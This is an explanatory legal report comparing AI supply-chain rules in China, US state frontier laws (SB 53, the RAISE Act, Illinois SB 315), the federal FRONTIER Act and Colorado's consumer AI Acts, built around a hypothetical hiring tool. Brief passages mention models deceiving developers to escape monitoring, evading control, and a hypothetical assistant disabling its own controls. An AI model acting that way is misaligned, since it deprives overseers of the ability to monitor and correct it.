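In China, Lab A would file its model, and Firm B would register the careers chatbot and name Lab A's model in it. Firm B would still have a provider's ordinary duties, including those on content, complaints and labelling. If it fine-tuned the model substantially, it should expect to need its own filing, since the regulator would not have examined the modified model. China has published no threshold for substantial fine-tuning comparable to the EU's one-third of training compute. If Lab A had never filed, Firm B could not take the lighter registration route. Lab A therefore has a commercial reason to file even when it has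 no public product, because its customers need a filed model to build on.

The system covers models that run on a device as well as those on a server. Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026) lists seven generative AI services on mobile phones that completed filing in July. Regulators have also stepped up enforcement. According to Legal 500, the CAC launched a national campaign in April 2026 against problems including missing filings, weak content review and missing labels. Merits & Tree reports that the campaign's first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products.

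### Services that act like a companion

The newest provider duties come from the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which the CAC and four other agencies published on 10 April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the measures cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, provided that these involve no such interaction. Firm B's careers chatbot is therefore exempt as long as it sticks to careers. It might not be exempt if Firm B gave it a name and a personality and had it regularly console users about job rejections.

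| Situation | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Before launching the service or adding such a feature | Carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office |
| On reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users | Do so again |
| After a major technical change, or if national security or the public interest is at risk | Do so again |
| Every user | Make clear that the user is dealing with AI, and let them leave easily |
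| Two hours of continuous use | Show a reminder of how long the user has been on |
| Signs of dependence | Remind the user, by pop-up, that the content is AI-generated |
| Extreme emotion | Generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help |
| Threat to life, such as suicidal intent | Intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Offer no virtual partners or relatives, provide a minor mode and parental controls, and obtain a guardian's consent for under-14s |
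| Elderly users | Give guidance on healthy use and display risk warnings |
| Chat records | Let users copy and delete them, and obtain separate consent before training on sensitive personal information in them |

Even a small service needs an assessment before launch. It must do another once it reaches either of the two user thresholds. A service with 300,000 registered users, of whom 120,000 return each month, would therefore need a second assessment.

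The final text is mostly milder than the December 2025 draft. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) notes that the draft covered all human-like AI and required a human to take over the conversation in cases such as suicidal thoughts. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, but it adds a ban on virtual partners for minors.

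Fines under these measures cannot exceed 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation has endangered life and caused harm. An order to stop the service would hurt a large company far more.

The question of who counts as the provider also arises here. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of Human-Like AI Interaction Services*, argue that the measures leave the position of the regulated party unclear, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. In the example, Firm B would be a direct provider because it talks to the user, and Lab A would presumably be an indirect one. The proposal makes sense for a duty such as contacting a guardian, because Lab A has no guardian's telephone number and may not know that a user is a child. Lab A does, however, decide how readily its model flatters people.

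### Who pays when AI causes harm

All these rules concern a company's relations with the regulator. A person who wants compensation has to go to court, where the roles are different. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its *Opinion on Lawfully Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has 24 articles and refers throughout to developers, providers and users. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* classes it as a judicial policy document, neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, but lower courts can be expected to follow it.

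Under Article 3, the claimant must show that the defendant was at fault under the Civil Code, unless a statute expressly provides for strict liability or presumes fault. Courts are to consider the setting in which the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how serious and widespread the risks were. For developers and providers, courts also consider what they did to prevent or reduce the harm and what was technically possible. For users, courts also consider how far they could foresee and control the harm. Under Article 2, courts are to take account of the differences between general-purpose and specialised models, and between open and closed ones.

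This covers companies that the Interim Measures don't, because Article 3 applies whether or not a company offers a service to the public. The rejected applicant could sue Employer E, Firm B or Lab A. Employer E would be liable for setting a cut-off score whose effects it could have foreseen, and Firm B for not testing the tool on older applicants if such a test was feasible. Lab A would probably be the hardest to hold liable, since it is furthest from the decision. The applicant may have a better chance with a claim for mishandling personal data, because the Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault.

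For generative services, Article 7 sets a rule much like the one for websites that host other people's posts. If a model produces something that damages a person's reputation or privacy, that person can notify the provider, with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. A provider that fails to act in time is liable for the harm. A user who deliberately gets the model to produce such content is also liable, and the provider shares that liability if it ignores a notice.

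This is in some tension with Article 9 of the Interim Measures, because the provider is a content producer in relation to the regulator but closer to a host in relation to a person it has defamed. According to *The Supreme Court Draws a Red Line for AI* (Cheng, 2026), Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explained at the press conference that the output depends on the training data, the model's parameters and the user's prompt, and that there is far too much of it for a provider to predict and check each answer. That reasoning is convincing for an isolated error, but less so for a fault that the provider could have found by testing. For such faults, the general factors in Article 3 ought to matter more than whether anyone sent a notice.

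Lower courts had been moving the same way. In a case over a chatbot's false statements, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that generative AI is a service, not a product, so strict product liability does not apply. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, the court reasoned that such systems lack stable quality measures that anyone could inspect, and that strict liability would burden providers too heavily. The court still expected providers to take reasonable technical measures to improve accuracy, offer a way to correct errors and warn users clearly. Legal 500 also describes another case, in which a court refused to excuse the operator of an AI search function that had defamed someone. *Legal Daily*'s *Translating the Rules* (2026) explains that physical products such as self-driving cars remain under product liability.

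The Opinion's clearest attempt to divide liability along the supply chain is its separate test for copyright cases. *Supreme Court Releases First Judicial Rules on AI* (Liu, 2026) reports that Li Jian, the judge who heads the court's intellectual property division, said liability should match a party's control and duty of care. Courts consider, for example, who supplied the training data, what part each party played in producing the content and who profited. The copyright holder must first show that the AI generated the content and that it closely resembles the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, the training process and how the model works, which partly addresses the problem that outsiders can't see into the model. Developers who release code modules as free open-source software and publicly explain the modules' functions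 and security risks may escape liability.

During drafting, members of the court's judicial committee took a stricter view of developers than the fault rule might suggest. They wanted judges to restrain the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to the court's own account in *People's Court Daily*'s *Technology Is Not an Exemption Card* (2026). The Opinion is only three months old, so it is unknown how far judgments will reflect these views.

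### How far the rules are moving upstream

Most duties under China's AI rules still begin when a service is offered to the public. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time, but its new Article 20 is addressed to the state and requires nothing of Lab A. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the government will support research, data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen the monitoring and assessment of risks. The article matters because regulators can cite it as a statutory basis for further rules.

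The AI Ethics Review Measures, issued in spring 2026, go further by requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed. Outside experts must also examine three kinds of project: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models that can mobilise public opinion; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk. The measures apply to research and development, so Lab A would have to comply even for a model it never released. However, the three categories are largely unrelated to a model's size or general ability, and a model that was very good at finding software vulnerabilities would not obviously fall within them.

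Non-binding guidance covers more ground. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, updated it in September 2025 and released version 3.0 in September 2026. The framework has no legal force, though Legal 500 credits it with influencing later rules and standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interpreted the 2025 update as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out more binding law. The government's May 2026 opinions on AI agents are also policy rather than law.

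A general AI law would be the natural place for duties on developers, but no official draft has appeared. In 2023 observers expected a first draft in late 2024. The State Council's legislative plan of May 2026 calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, and in July the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, did the same. AI Safety in China also cites two April articles in state media that argued that conditions were not yet right for a unified law, and that such a law would be too rigid for a technology that changes this fast.

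Scholars have also written three drafts of their own, none of which has official standing. The one from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes special duties for foundation models (large general-purpose models) and licences for high-risk activities. The most recent, which scholars at Nanjing University published in April 2026, sets out separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users. Under that draft, Employer E would have a role of its own, which it lacks under the current rules, and Lab A would have duties as a developer even if it offered nothing to the public.

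## What do US frontier laws require of the companies that train the largest models?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted the kind of developer duties that Chinese scholars have only proposed. These state laws apply to a company that trains a sufficiently large model, even if it never offers that model to anyone. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Congress has been considering a federal law that could override parts of all three.

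### Who counts as a frontier developer

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not cover operators of large computing clusters or companies that spend heavily on fine-tuning a very large model.

California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification by the developer. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for the original training run and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

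A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has hardly any customers is not a large frontier developer, however capable its model is.

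"Deploy" means something different here than in the EU. A frontier developer deploys a model by making it available to someone else, so Lab A deploys its model when it sells access to Firm B.

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

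### What California requires of each tier

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
| Transparency report, by the time of release | Publish the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages, output types and release date, and a way to contact the company | Summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
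| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Nothing further |
| Internal use | No regular reports | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Make none about compliance with the framework |
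| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it what is happening |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company decides whether a model is capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The law doesn't set the thresholds or define how much risk is too much. The company chooses both, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't do what it wrote. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise little. But the framework is public, so anyone can see if a company's promises are much vaguer than its competitors'.

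SB 53's reporting duty covers only four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft if nobody had yet been killed or injured. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke the deception.

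SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

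Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no civil penalty under SB 53 for neglecting the reports. Their employees can still sue over retaliation.

### What New York copied and what it changed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. At one stage the bill also required outside audits, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which attributes their removal to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

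The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the state's frontier AI law by replacing its whole text with one that closely follows California's. The two laws have nearly identical thresholds (10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue), definitions of catastrophic risk, and required contents for the framework and the transparency report, so a large developer could probably write one framework for both states.

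New York gives a developer 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Lab A therefore can't delay its report by prolonging an internal investigation.

New York also creates a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, name its main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. It can also make regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could add duties without passing another statute. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power.

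The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. California's SB 53 has no equivalent clause. The RAISE Act would cover a model trained in Texas if the developer sold access to it in New York, but not if the model was trained and used only in Texas. New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, while California does not. The exemption has little effect for now, because few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

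The amended Act has no whistleblower section. A first violation can cost a company as much as $1 million and each later one as much as $3 million, so repeat offenders face higher penalties than in California. As in California, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

### Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two states' laws. Its main addition is an audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could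 pass.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits and some other duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
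| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The description of the Illinois reporting rules comes from a summary by Illinois Senate Republicans (2026), and the penalties and start dates come from Latham & Watkins. The Illinois law also reserves AI regulation to the state, so a city such as Chicago could not add its own frontier rules.

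Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed frontier bills too, but neither state had enacted one when Illinois became the third in July.

### The firms that these laws leave out

In the EU example, Lab A used 3 × 10^25 operations to train the model behind the CV tool. That is enough for the EU to presume systemic risk, but less than a third of the threshold in the American laws. Suppose Lab A used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the newer model that only its own staff use. That model would make Lab A a frontier developer, but none of the model-specific duties would apply to the model that read the rejected applicant's CV.

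Now suppose Lab A releases the newer model and Firm B rebuilds the CV tool on it. Lab A must publish a transparency report, which might warn against using the model to reject job applicants without human review. Firm B can read the report on Lab A's website. The frontier laws don't require Firm B to follow the report, though Lab A's contract might. Unlike the EU AI Act, they also don't entitle Firm B to any further technical information.

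According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, license or host other companies' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers under New York law. That excludes Cloud C, Reseller D and Employer E, and also Firm B if it only calls the model through a programming interface.

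Firm B does not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Lab A's model, even though the result contains all of the original training. The definition counts only the computing power that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use", and Firm B used about 10^21 operations. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations to modify Lab A's newer model would exceed the EU's guideline of one third of the original training compute, and could become a model provider there. Under the three states' frontier laws, it would have no duties unless its own use reached 10^26 operations.

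The frontier laws also don't address the applicant's kind of loss, because even a tool that rejected every applicant over 50 in California would cause no deaths or property damage. The applicant would need to rely on discrimination law or a state consumer law on AI decisions, such as Colorado's.

Leaving Firm B out makes sense for hiring, since Lab A's duties were never meant to cover hiring, but it is harder to defend for the catastrophic risks that the laws do address. Suppose Firm B also runs an automated software assistant on Lab A's model and notices the assistant disabling the controls placed on it. Firm B may report this to the state, because California and New York accept incident reports from the public, but it doesn't have to tell the state or Lab A. Lab A's reporting duty starts only when Lab A finds out. If the incident leads to harm, the RAISE Act expressly preserves a large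 developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

### What the June 2026 draft would have left to the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law. In AI policy, the dispute over pre-emption is about who may impose duties on developers, and so partly about which companies have any. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

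On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year suspension of state laws on AI development. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft exempted laws of general applicability and rules that apply after a model's deployment, such as those on companion chatbots, but could have displaced all three state frontier laws. The suspension extended beyond laws on catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it would also cover California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data (Roll Call, 2026).

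Under this division, Lab A would have answered to federal authorities for how it trained its model, and Employer E to its state for how it used the CV tool. It would have been less clear which of the two Firm B answered to, because a state rule requiring it to test the tool for age bias before selling it protects people from a particular use, but the testing happens during development.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would pre-empt so much state law.

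### What the FRONTIER Act proposes

On 23 July the same sponsors introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but has three tiers of duties, and each higher tier includes all the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Finances over the previous 36 months, with affiliates | Main duties added |
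|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish transparency reports; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo an annual compliance audit; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed verification organisation to assess the company continuously |

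Development spending and revenue together are a better measure than revenue alone, but a company must meet both thresholds to leave the lowest tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold almost nothing would remain in that tier.

Unlike the Illinois auditors, the licensed verifiers would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would report at least every six months. The bill also drops the injury condition from the definition of an incident, so Lab A would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours of learning of the theft, even if nobody was hurt.

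The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This emergency power is the only part of the bill that might bind a company in Firm B's position. Unless an order says otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned and compressed versions of the model. It binds the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them in the suspended activity. It is unclear whether an ordinary customer with its own copy of the weights "acts in concert" with the developer.

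Section 9 has no three-year limit, but it covers much less than the June draft. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. The sponsors meant this to cover existing laws too, although "new" could be read as sparing them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets.

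States could still enforce their general laws, regulate deployers and users, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases and use of AI. The age-bias test for Firm B's tool should also survive because it is unrelated to catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 should survive too.

The bill's federal duties start at 10^26 operations, but its ban on state rules protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size. A company that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have no duties under the bill, and no state could make it publish an assessment of catastrophic risk.

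### Where Congress stood in November 2026

On 19 November Trahan released a new summary that changed section 9 to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would still apply. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was not yet out. If the final wording matches the summary, Lab A would have to meet the federal requirements and any stricter state ones, such as New York's requirement to file with its new office.

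This gives the technology industry much less than it wanted. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also a poor guide to the effect of frontier laws, because nearly all of the 131 state AI laws CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 cover other subjects, and the three frontier statutes share most of their definitions and apply to only a handful of companies.

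The House had not voted on H.R. 9925 by the end of November. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. The state laws stand until Congress passes a law that overrides them, and New York's and Illinois's will take effect on schedule unless a court intervenes.

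## How do US state consumer laws share duties between developers and deployers?

State consumer laws may help the rejected applicant more than the frontier laws do, because they regulate AI by its use. Colorado has made the most detailed attempt to divide duties between developers and deployers, in two successive laws. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was the first broad state law on AI decisions, but the state never enforced it. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026, is narrower and replaces the earlier law from 1 January 2027.

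Both Acts cover consequential decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and government services.

### The two Colorado Acts side by side

The 2024 Act would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". This meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact on grounds such as age, race or disability, so a tool that disadvantaged older applicants could count even if nobody intended it. The 2026 Act drops this duty. It relies on documents, notices and human review, and leaves discrimination to existing civil rights law.

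| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Systems that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one | Tools whose output materially influences a consequential decision |
| Developer | Whoever develops or substantially modifies an AI system | Whoever develops or sells a covered tool, makes a component meant for one, or modifies a tool so that it becomes one |
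| Deployer | Whoever uses a high-risk system | Whoever uses a covered tool |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, for both | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployer: every year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification, with an exemption for some firms with fewer than 50 staff | None |
| Documents owed to deployers | Uses, training data, limitations, bias evaluation, safeguards, and material for the impact assessment | Intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions, and notice of material updates |
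| Reports of discrimination | Both must inform the attorney general within 90 days | None |
| Notice before the decision | Directly to the person, with the system's purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Notice after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's contribution, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days: the decision, the tool's role, and how to ask for more |
| Correction and review | Correction of wrong data; an appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Correction of wrong data; human review if commercially reasonable |
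| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defence for companies that find and fix a violation and follow a recognised risk framework | Attorney general only, with 60 days to fix a violation where possible, until 2030 |

Both Acts treat a violation as a deceptive trade practice, and Colorado's consumer protection law allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 for each one. Under the 2026 Act, the attorney general doesn't have to offer the 60 days to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

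The 2026 Act requires much less documentation than the 2024 Act. Under the 2024 Act, Firm B would have had to tell Employer E how it had evaluated the CV tool for performance and bias. Under the 2026 Act, it has to disclose only the limitations and risks it knows about. If Firm B never tested the tool on applicants over 50, it may have nothing to disclose about them. Employer E doesn't have to test the tool either, so the Act doesn't require anyone in the supply chain to check for age bias.

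The right to human review is more demanding as written. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. If the applicant asked for a review, Employer E would need to have someone read the CV itself. But an employer owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and one that receives thousands of requests may argue that reading every CV again would cost too much.

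### Which companies count as developers

Firm B is a developer under both Acts. Lab A's position is less certain under the 2026 Act, which covers the maker of a component only if the component is meant for use in a covered tool, for instance because of the maker's advertising or contracts. The Act also excludes a company that doesn't actually know that someone has built its component into such a tool. Lab A is therefore a developer if it signs a contract with Firm B to supply a model for scoring job applicants, but not if it sells general access to its model and has never heard of the CV tool.

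Reseller D counts as a developer under the 2026 Act because it sells the tool. Under the 2024 Act, it would not have counted as one unless it had modified the system. Its duties under the 2026 Act may be slight, since a developer must provide documents only for tools it developed itself.

The 2024 and 2026 Acts also treat modifications differently. Suppose Employer E retrains the CV tool on the people it has hired over the past ten years, most of whom were young. This could create a new risk of age discrimination without changing what the tool is for. Under the 2024 Act, a deliberate change that created such a risk would generally have made Employer E a developer. Under the 2026 Act, a modification makes a deployer a developer only if it materially changes the tool's intended use, so Employer E would remain a deployer.

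Colorado's 2026 Act doesn't cover HR staff who use a general chat assistant only to summarise CVs, a case the EU AI Act leaves unclear. If the assistant scores or ranks candidates in a way that materially influences who gets the job, Employer E is likely to be a deployer. Lab A would probably still not be a developer, as long as it didn't market the assistant for hiring.

Draft rules in Colorado would require some companies to pass information down the supply chain. The August version of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) adds the role of "midstream developer" for a company that builds someone else's covered tool into its own. Such a company would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documents and make them available to its customers. The draft gives the example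 of a company that builds an application on other firms' large language models, as Firm B does. But the rule may achieve little for the CV tool, because Lab A has no documents to hand over if it isn't a developer.

### How a court would divide the applicant's loss

Neither Act lets the applicant sue for a breach of the Act. The applicant would have to sue under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, and for those claims the 2026 Act is stricter for developers than the 2024 Act. It expressly provides that a developer, as well as a deployer, may be liable, and that the court must divide liability between them according to their relative fault. The 2024 Act had no rule on dividing damages.

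The main alternative is joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the whole award from any one defendant. That defendant must then recover the others' shares from them. A 2025 bill would have applied this rule to developers and deployers, but the legislature amended the bill so that it only delayed the 2024 Act.

Suppose the applicant lost $100,000 in pay because of age discrimination. Firm B sold the tool for use in hiring without testing it on older applicants, and Employer E ignored an instruction to have a recruiter check low scores. The court puts 60% of the fault on Firm B and 40% on Employer E.

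| | Each defendant pays its own share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | Firm B pays $60,000 and Employer E $40,000 | The same, once the defendants have settled up |
| Firm B can pay only $10,000 | Employer E pays $40,000, and the applicant receives $50,000 | Employer E pays $90,000, and the applicant receives $100,000 |

The two rules differ only when a defendant can't pay or the applicant can't reach it. The applicant bears that risk under the first rule and the remaining defendant bears it under the second. AI start-ups often fail, so the risk is real. The 2026 Act creates no joint and several liability but leaves in place any that existing law allows. Since 1986, Colorado has generally limited defendants in injury cases to their own shares of the damages, so Employer E would probably pay $40,000.

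A developer is liable under these provisions only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If Firm B had offered the CV tool only for hiring, and Employer E used it to choose which existing staff to dismiss, Firm B would not be liable under this section. Firm B therefore has a reason to describe its product narrowly, and not only in the small print, because advertising the tool for "every HR decision" would expose it to liability for the dismissals.

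The Act also stops the stronger party from using a contract to undo this division of liability. If Firm B's standard terms required Employer E to reimburse it for discrimination damages, the clause would be void, and Firm B would still have to pay its own $60,000. The ban doesn't protect Employer E if Employer E used the tool for a purpose Firm B didn't intend and Firm B had supplied the required documents. Either company may still buy insurance.

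### Whether an employer can assess a tool it bought

Business groups object that deployers can't supply information they have never had, as Crenshaw (2026) argues for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The draft rules of 6 October would require a deployer to name the sources of the personal data behind an adverse decision, including individual data brokers, schools and former employers. They would also presume that the deployer knows which sources its vendor and the vendor's data broker used. If an applicant asked for data that an employer didn't hold, the employer would have 15 days to list every third party that did.

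The Chamber wants deployers to name only categories of sources and to answer only for their direct suppliers. It represents companies that would have to trace the sources, but its complaint fits the "accountability horizon" in AI supply chains. The Act also gives the complaint some support, because it requires deployers to give details of the data only to the extent that the developer has given them the necessary information.

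The argument is weaker as a reason to free deployers from any duty to assess the tool. Only Employer E knows how it uses the tool and whom it has rejected. Suppose 600 applicants are under 50 and 400 are older. If 120 of the younger applicants and 32 of the older ones pass, the pass rates are 20% and 8%. Employer E could find this gap with a spreadsheet if it knew the applicants' ages, without seeing Lab A's training data, but it would probably need Firm B's help to find the cause. The 2024 Act came closer to this division of labour by requiring the deployer to assess the tool using what it reasonably knew and the developer to supply much of the other information needed.

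The Chamber also disputes the October draft's test for when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Regulators would presume that it did if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A recruiter who read the CV independently and agreed with a low score would trigger the presumption, though Employer E could rebut it with evidence of the independent review. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. But without some presumption, an employer could claim after every rejection that its recruiter would have made the same decision without the tool, and the applicant would have no way to check.

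### The xAI lawsuit and the unfinished rules

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, asked a federal court to block the 2024 Act, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. According to ChatAI's *xAI vs. Colorado*, xAI mainly argued that the Act would violate the constitutional right to free speech by forcing Grok to give answers that matched the state's views on diversity and fairness. xAI also argued that the Act was too vague and regulated conduct outside Colorado.

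The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI rules. The department made a separate argument based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, alleging that the Act required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The 2024 Act did exempt the use of AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

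Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines. On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after that ruling. xAI agreed not to file the request until Weiser had finished making rules, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

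Less than three weeks later, Colorado replaced the law that xAI was challenging. The case was still open in October, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement remained suspended. It is unclear whether the pause protects companies that break the 2026 Act. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that the lawsuit might delay the 2026 Act. But the Act contains neither the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination nor the diversity exemption, so the Justice Department would need a different argument. xAI could still object to compulsory disclosures, though a duty to give customers instructions has much less to do with what Grok tells its users.

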